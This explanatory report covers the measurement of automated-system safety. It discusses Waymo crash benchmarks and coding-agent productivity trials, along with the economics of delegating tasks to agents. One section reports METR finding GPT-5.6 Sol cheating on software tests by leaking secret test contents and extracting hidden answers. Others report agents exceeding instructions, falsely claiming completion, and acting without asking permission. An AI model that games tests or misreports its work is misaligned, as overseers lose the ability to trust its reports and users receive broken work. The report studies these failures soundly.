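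Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than five times the 1.27 estimated by Teoh and colleagues. Waymo's figure is higher partly because it gives more weight to busy streets and adjusts for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported, which raises it by about 47%. The benchmarks also cover different years, and Teoh and colleagues include the surrounding urban area. Waymo reports a rate of 0.67 for its own cars, which is 90% below its benchmark and 47% below Teoh and colleagues' benchmark. Waymo's cars do better on either benchmark, but the size of the advantage is much less certain than the narrow intervals suggest.

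### What remains unmatched

Neither study adjusts for the time of day, although Waymo acknowledges in its notes that crash rates are higher late at night. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Without mileage for each speed limit, nobody can tell whether Waymo's cars use slow roads more or crash more often per mile on them.

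Waymo's cars are also newer than most. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re that accounts for this. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern safety features. The age of the car therefore explains little of the difference, at least for claims.

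A stronger objection is that many driverless cars are empty. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS study's crashes had nobody inside, so fewer people could get hurt. Jang found that 28% of driverless-car crashes caused an injury, compared with 44% when the driverless car had passengers and 66% for human drivers. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the gap between driverless cars and human drivers. Waymo replies that its injury figures include people outside the car, and that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside. Its rate of crashes with an airbag deployment is 82% lower than that of human drivers. This is good evidence that empty cars don't explain the whole difference, but they still make the injury figures look better than the driving alone would.

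The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. That suits a city deciding whether to allow the taxis, because those people are on its roads. For a passenger, the better comparison is with whoever would otherwise drive. If the IIHS ratio of 0.32 applies to her trips, she is safer driving herself only if she crashes less than a third as often as the average driver. Some careful, sober drivers may do so, though probably fewer than think they do. Someone choosing between a Waymo and an Uber would want a comparison with professional drivers. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) makes that comparison for San Francisco, but with only about a million driverless Waymo miles. Waymo says that public data for ride-hailing drivers still don't cover the full range of crash outcomes.

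### Why deaths need so many miles

In 2013, US traffic killed 32,719 people, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated for RAND, a research institute, how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they do better. If deaths occur independently at a rate of r per mile, the chance of none in n miles is e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below r, the chance of seeing no deaths at that rate must be no more than 5%:

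e^(−rn) ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ −ln(0.05)/r ≈ 3.0/r.

With r at 1.09 per 100 million, n is about 275 million miles. At the 2024 rate of 1.20, it is 250 million.

The requirement rises quickly if someone dies. The table also uses a benchmark from roads more like Waymo's. In the IIHS study, human drivers had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This rate counts every vehicle in a fatal crash, as Waymo does for its own crashes, whereas the national rate counts deaths.

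| Fatal events observed | Miles needed at 1.09 | Miles needed at 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 216 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 286 million |

By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in the four cities and Atlanta. That is close to 275 million, but the zero-death calculation no longer applies because a person died in January 2025, when a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. Waymo's software was not at fault, but the crash counts because the benchmark for human drivers also includes fatal crashes that weren't their fault. Waymo says it still has too few miles to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths, and it doesn't report them separately.

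Small improvements take even longer to establish. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's estimate that it would take 5 billion miles to show a 20% lower death rate. Over that distance, we would expect about 54.5 deaths at the human rate and 43.6 at the lower rate. The lower count has a standard deviation of about 6.6, and a one-sided 95% test needs a gap of 1.645 times that, or 10.9 deaths, which matches the difference between the two counts. The same paper criticises such estimates for using the bell curve, which is inaccurate for very small counts. This criticism doesn't apply to the 275-million-mile figure, which uses the exact probability of seeing no deaths.

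More common harms can be measured much sooner than deaths. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than its benchmark, or about 3 instead of 58. Deaths have probably fallen too, but it is harder to say by how much, because fatal crashes may have different causes from serious nonfatal ones. Waymo has also simulated past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In the simulations, its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who caused them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they depend on the company's own simulation.

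### Pooling miles across software updates

All these calculations treat Waymo as a single driver, but Waymo keeps changing its software. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles by December 2025, so it added more than a third of the total in the first half of 2026. The pooled record therefore mixes old and new releases, on a changing set of streets. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. The software may have improved, but the mix of cities also changed, and with 16 crashes in 2023 and 47 in 2024, the difference could be due to chance.

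Waymo replies that researchers routinely pool different versions of a safety technology, such as automatic braking from several manufacturers, and that splitting the miles by software release would make each estimate less certain. Waymo also checks every release against its own safety criteria before using it. Pooling is a fair way to measure the service's record so far, but it is a weaker guide to the next release, because an update can introduce the same fault into every car in the fleet.

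A software release used for two months at the pace of early 2026 would cover about 34 million miles. At Waymo's usual rate, there would be about 23 injury crashes over that distance. If a release doubled that rate, there would be about 46, and the company would notice. But a release twice as deadly as the average American driver would cause an average of 0.7 deaths over the same distance, and almost half the time it would cause none.

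## Coding agents: people choose which tasks to hand over

Like drivers who choose which roads to use assistance on, programmers choose which tasks to give a coding agent, a program that edits code and runs commands to carry out written instructions. They can also choose which tasks researchers see. These choices make it hard to measure how much time agents save, even in a randomised trial.

### The 2025 trial

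*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by researchers at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. The trial involved 16 developers of open-source software, which anyone can read and help to write. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

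Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none, and most chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. The developers defined all 246 tasks before the toss, so the results couldn't favor AI just because developers using it split their work into smaller tasks.

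| | Change in time when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The confidence interval for the measured slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning them up. Being allowed to use a tool shouldn't slow down someone who knows when to ignore it, so the developers were probably using AI on the wrong tasks or persisting with it for too long. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which could be worth a little extra time.

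After months of using the tools, the developers still mistakenly believed that AI was saving them time. They never saw how long the same task would take both with and without AI.

The result is now mainly of historical interest because the developers used models from early 2025. Becker and colleagues think the developers' familiarity with these large, mature projects contributed to the slowdown.

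### Tasks missing from the follow-up

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (interval −38% to +9%) and the new ones 4% less (−15% to +9%). METR considers these estimates unreliable because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. Other developers declined to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

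Random assignment makes the comparison fair only for the tasks that enter the trial. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks. Sixty take 2 hours with or without AI, and the other 40 take 5 hours by hand but 1 hour with AI.

| Tasks she submits | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 320 | 160 | −50% |
| 70, holding back 30 of the 40 that suit AI | 170 | 130 | −24% |
| 60, holding back all 40 | 120 | 120 | 0% |

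In the second row, a perfectly run trial would measure a saving of 24%, which is correct for the 70 tasks but less than half the saving on her whole workload. Submitting ten times as many tasks in the same way would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be too low for her whole workload.

Some developers also abandoned tasks when the coin toss ruled out AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. If the developer in the second row abandons every 5-hour task she would have to do without AI, her remaining tasks without AI take 2 hours on average. Her tasks with AI take 1.86 hours on average, so the measured saving drops to 7%.

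METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true time savings, but this depends on developers being able to tell which tasks suit AI. If they can't, the tasks they held back would save as much time on average as the rest, and the estimates wouldn't be biased. The 2025 developers were badly wrong about the average effect of AI, so their guesses about particular tasks may also have been poor. Still, a developer who expects to save 18 hours on a task is unlikely to be completely mistaken, so METR is probably right about the direction of the bias, though nobody knows how large it is.

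METR is considering paying more for shorter, more intensive trials, giving everyone fixed tasks, or assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none. Fixed tasks would prevent developers from holding any back, but developers could no longer choose which tasks to hand over, and that choice is part of what makes an agent useful.

### Which tasks the saving is measured on

Developers also change what they work on when an agent speeds up some of their tasks. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who works 8 hours a day. Documents and pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for colleagues to approve) at first take her an hour each, and she writes four of each a day. When AI halves the time for a pull request, she still writes four documents but now writes eight pull requests.

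Measured by her old day's work, which would now take 6 hours instead of 8, she is 33% more productive. Measured by her new day's work, which would once have taken 12 hours, the gain is 50%. If the value of her work is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, it rises from 4 to 5.66, or 41%. When people choose their tasks sensibly, the gain in value lies between the two productivity figures, which can be far apart. If AI instead cut the time for a pull request from 5 hours to 1, the productivity gains would be 67% and 200%, and value would rise by 124%.

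Estimates of time saved that are based on what people now do with agents are therefore likely to be too high. METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members' work with a coding agent and estimate how long each task would have taken by hand. The tasks appeared to go 1.5 to 13 times faster with the agent, but the researcher who did the analysis calls this a soft upper bound on the real gain. Epoch AI, a research organisation, warns that its own estimates may also be too high, because engineers without AI would have built less or something different.

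People's own estimates of the value they gain are more modest. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents put the value of their work with AI at 1.3 times its value without AI in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest figures of any group, possibly because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

### Pull requests, merges and reverts

A company can count what its programmers produce instead of asking anyone for an estimate. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests (sets of changes added to the shared code) per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

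The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times, but not all of that is due to AI. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among colleagues whose use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that, at the level of use reached by April 2026, AI raised output to 1.46 times what it would have been. Two stricter methods gave average gains from adoption of only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. Developers also chose when to adopt AI and how heavily to use it, so the exact size of the gain remains uncertain.

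AI seems to have helped mostly with newer code. Adoption raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022. The 12% increase in older projects was not statistically significant, which fits the poor results on mature projects in METR's first trial.

The company's reviewers had trouble keeping up:

| | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |
| Reviewed by at least one colleague | 89% | 68% |
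| Reviewed with a colleague's written comments | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. By the end, almost a third of pull requests had no review from a colleague. The company had wanted AI to write more code, and it ended up delegating much of the checking as well.

Reverts, which undo earlier changes, did not rise as a share of pull requests. This is some evidence that quality didn't fall sharply, but a revert happens only after someone notices a fault and decides to undo the change. If colleagues read less of the code, they may notice fewer faults. He and colleagues acknowledge that reverts miss many defects and don't measure how hard the code will be to maintain.

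They also checked whether developers had met the target by splitting up their work. This is unlikely, because the typical pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold at the April 2026 level of use, more than pull requests overall. Developers may have finally fixed old bugs, or the new code may have had more bugs, and the data don't show which. None of these checks measures what the extra code achieved for the company's customers.

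### Passing the test without doing the job

Agents can sometimes pass automatic tests without solving the problem, even though such tests seem to be a firmer measure of success because they check whether a program does what it should. METR (2026) found this behaviour when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. In one task, the model hid code in its early submissions that revealed what the secret tests would check. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR counts this as cheating, and detected it more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

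METR summarises a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depends on how one scores the cheating:

| How cheating counts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
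| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. OpenAI had the right to approve the post before publication, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

Someone deciding whether to delegate should count cheating as failure, because a program that passes the tests without doing the job is useless and may look finished. This could understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it couldn't cheat. Excluding the cheating doesn't fix this, because it removes the tasks on which the model cheated, which left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

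### The success rate at which handing over pays

An agent with a 50% time horizon of 11 hours isn't necessarily worth using for every 11-hour task. In a note published by METR (2026), one of the researchers who developed the measure points out that people spend time instructing the agent and checking its output, and that some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time.

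The expected-loss rule shows where such figures come from. Measure everything in hours of the developer's time. Let T be the time she would need to do the task herself, d the time to write instructions, c the time to check the result and r the time to repair a failure. If the agent succeeds with probability p, and she always does the task correctly herself and catches every failure, she should hand it over when

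d + c + (1 − p)r < T, or p > 1 − (T − d − c)/r.

In the original rule, the agent's expected loss is (1 − p)r, her own is zero, and k is d + c − T.

| Task | T | d | c | r | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long task, redone by hand after a failure | 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 4 | 25% |
| Same task, but failures are hard to untangle | 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 6 | 50% |
| Short task that is slow to check | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 75% |

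A person can break even on time by giving a coding agent a long task that is easy to check, even if the agent fails three times out of four. If instructing the agent and checking its work take as long as doing the task, even an agent that always succeeds saves no time.

The developer in the table delegates the work but keeps the final decision, because she reads the code before merging it. If she merges it unread, she saves the 0.75 hours of checking, but failures reach the users. If each failure takes 200 hours to fix, the break-even rate for the 4-hour task is 1 − 3.75/200, or 98.1%.

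Real checking is somewhere in between. If she catches nine out of ten failures, the average failure takes up (0.9 × 4) + (0.1 × 200) = 23.6 hours, and the break-even rate is 1 − 3/23.6, or 87%. With these numbers, reading the code before merging is worthwhile unless the agent succeeds more than about 99.6% of the time.

All these rates assume that the developer makes no mistakes. If 2% of her own attempts also led to a 200-hour failure, doing the task herself would take 8 hours on average, including the time lost to failures. The break-even rate would drop from 87% to 70% with checking, and from 98% to 96% without it.

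The time an agent saves doesn't always grow in proportion to its success rate. The METR researcher warns that as agents improve, the remaining failures may be more complex and take longer to fix. If the success rate rises from 80% to 90% but the average repair goes from 4 hours to 8, the expected repair time stays at 0.8 hours per task.

Developers also need a lot of evidence to know that an agent is above the higher thresholds. After 20 successes in a row, a developer can be 95% confident only that the agent succeeds more than 86% of the time. That success rate is plenty for the tasks in the table but far too low for merging code without reading it. The METR researcher estimates that testers would need about 300 highly diverse tasks of each length to measure performance at 99% reliability.

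In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose a framework for delegating to agents, which considers many of the same costs. They recommend considering how easily someone can verify the result and whether anyone can undo it. A mathematical proof that software can check has a very small c, while open-ended research needs either a trusted agent or expensive oversight. Deleting a database or emailing a customer can't be undone, so a failure does serious harm. They add that for critical work, monitoring an AI agent may cost so much that delegating to a person is cheaper.

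### Failures that users do not notice

The calculation with imperfect checking assumed that the developer is equally likely to miss a minor failure and a disastrous one. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) found reason to doubt this in *Babysitting AI Agents*. They searched 163,487 Reddit posts for cases in which an agent had carried out a task in a way the user didn't want, such as exceeding its instructions or falsely reporting that it had finished. From these they identified 23 kinds of failure, which they asked 73 experienced users about. The kinds that users rated most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice.

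Which failures the developer misses can change the break-even rate a lot. Suppose she would lose 100 hours by missing any of nine failures in ten and 1,100 hours by missing the tenth, so the average is still 200. If she misses one failure in ten at random, the break-even rate stays at 87%. If she misses only the severe ones, the average loss per failure is 113.6 hours (3.6 from the failures she catches plus 110 from those she misses), and the break-even rate rises to 97%.

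The users rated how noticeable each failure would be, but nobody measured how often they missed one. Users who hadn't experienced a failure rated it harder to notice than users who had, so the ratings may partly reflect unfamiliarity. The posts can't show how common failures are, because people post about failures that annoy them and can't report ones they never notice.

One of the most common failures users experienced was an agent that kept running without making progress. According to Mittal and colleagues, researchers have paid little attention to this problem. Checking the work at the end won't prevent this waste, so the user has to check on the agent while it runs or set a limit in advance.

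### DelegationBench: acting or asking first

An agent could reduce the damage from failures by stopping to ask before a risky step, much as medical software can defer a difficult scan to a doctor. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests whether language models do this when they should. Each of its 156 short scenarios has an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse.

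The scenarios include 48 matched pairs designed to differ in one feature: whether the user requested the action, how much is at stake, whether someone can undo the action, or whether other people will see the result. In one pair, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files, and the proposed action moves a thumbnail to the bin in one scenario and deletes it permanently in the other. Three computer science students independently judged which response was right for each scenario, and Pochampally used the majority view as a reference.

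Ten models judged every scenario five times and agreed with the majority between 51% and 73% of the time. To test how much such a score shows, Pochampally wrote a crude rule based on certain words that suggest risk or missing information. The rule agreed with the students 69% of the time, a higher rate than eight of the ten models, but its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs (19%). The models changed how often they acted, in the direction the pair was designed to test, in 46% to 71% of pairs. The comparison is deliberately unfair because Pochampally wrote the rule after seeing the scenarios, but one counterexample is enough to show that a high agreement score doesn't guarantee that a model will act differently when a file can't be recovered.

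The wording of the question also affected how often models chose to act. When Pochampally presented the same decisions in five equivalent formats, the rate varied by 4 percentage points for the most consistent model and by 52.5 for the least consistent.

In 48 scenarios, the models had to do the task themselves with simulated tools and could ask the user a question at any time. Every model asked less often than it had chosen to ask for permission when judging the same scenarios. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. This model had agreed with the students more than any other model had, so a company that picked its agent by that score would have chosen one that almost never asked.

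Pochampally can't say what caused the drop, because several things changed when the models used tools. They didn't see a proposed action, had to respond in a different format and received no reminder that permission might be needed. The models do seem able to follow rules, since the three that Pochampally tested were correct at least 97% of the time when a written policy determined the right answer. So a user can probably get more from an agent by stating what needs permission than by relying on its judgment.

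The scenarios are invented, and the three students often disagreed, all choosing the same response in only 79 cases. In 8 of the 12 cases where the user had asked for something narrower, most of the students would have let the agent act, while the models nearly always held back. Another group of people might well judge the cases differently, which would change the agreement scores but not the drop in asking.

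### Several agents and one person

An agent that asked about everything would defeat the purpose of delegating, particularly when one person oversees several agents. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this situation. Each agent lacks one fact, such as the longest delivery time a buyer will accept. It can search old records for it, ask the person, or continue with work that doesn't depend on it. The model adds up penalties for delay, searching, interrupting the person and the time she spends answering.

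Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed, because it lowers the chance that the fact is in the records. Suppose that chance starts at 60%, and each search has a 50% chance of finding the fact if it is there. The first search then has a 30% chance of success. With each failure, the chance for the next search falls, first to 21%, then to 14%, then to 8%. After enough failures, asking is a better choice than searching again.

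An agent with other work to do may finish sooner if it asks its question early. If it has three hours of work that doesn't depend on the answer and the person takes two hours to reply, asking first lets it finish in three hours, while asking at the end takes five. But each question can delay the answer to another agent's question. Wang and colleagues prove that no ranking that considers each task separately always puts the questions in the best order. They propose a method that estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, it cost 18% to 31% less on average than three standard rules for when to ask, and came within 0.07% of the lowest possible cost.

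The model assumes that the agent knows a fact is missing, knows the chance of finding it and always receives a correct answer. An agent that doesn't recognise that it needs permission, as happened with many in DelegationBench, will never add its question to the queue. The method could help a busy person answer the right questions first, but she would still have to check the work of agents that didn't ask.
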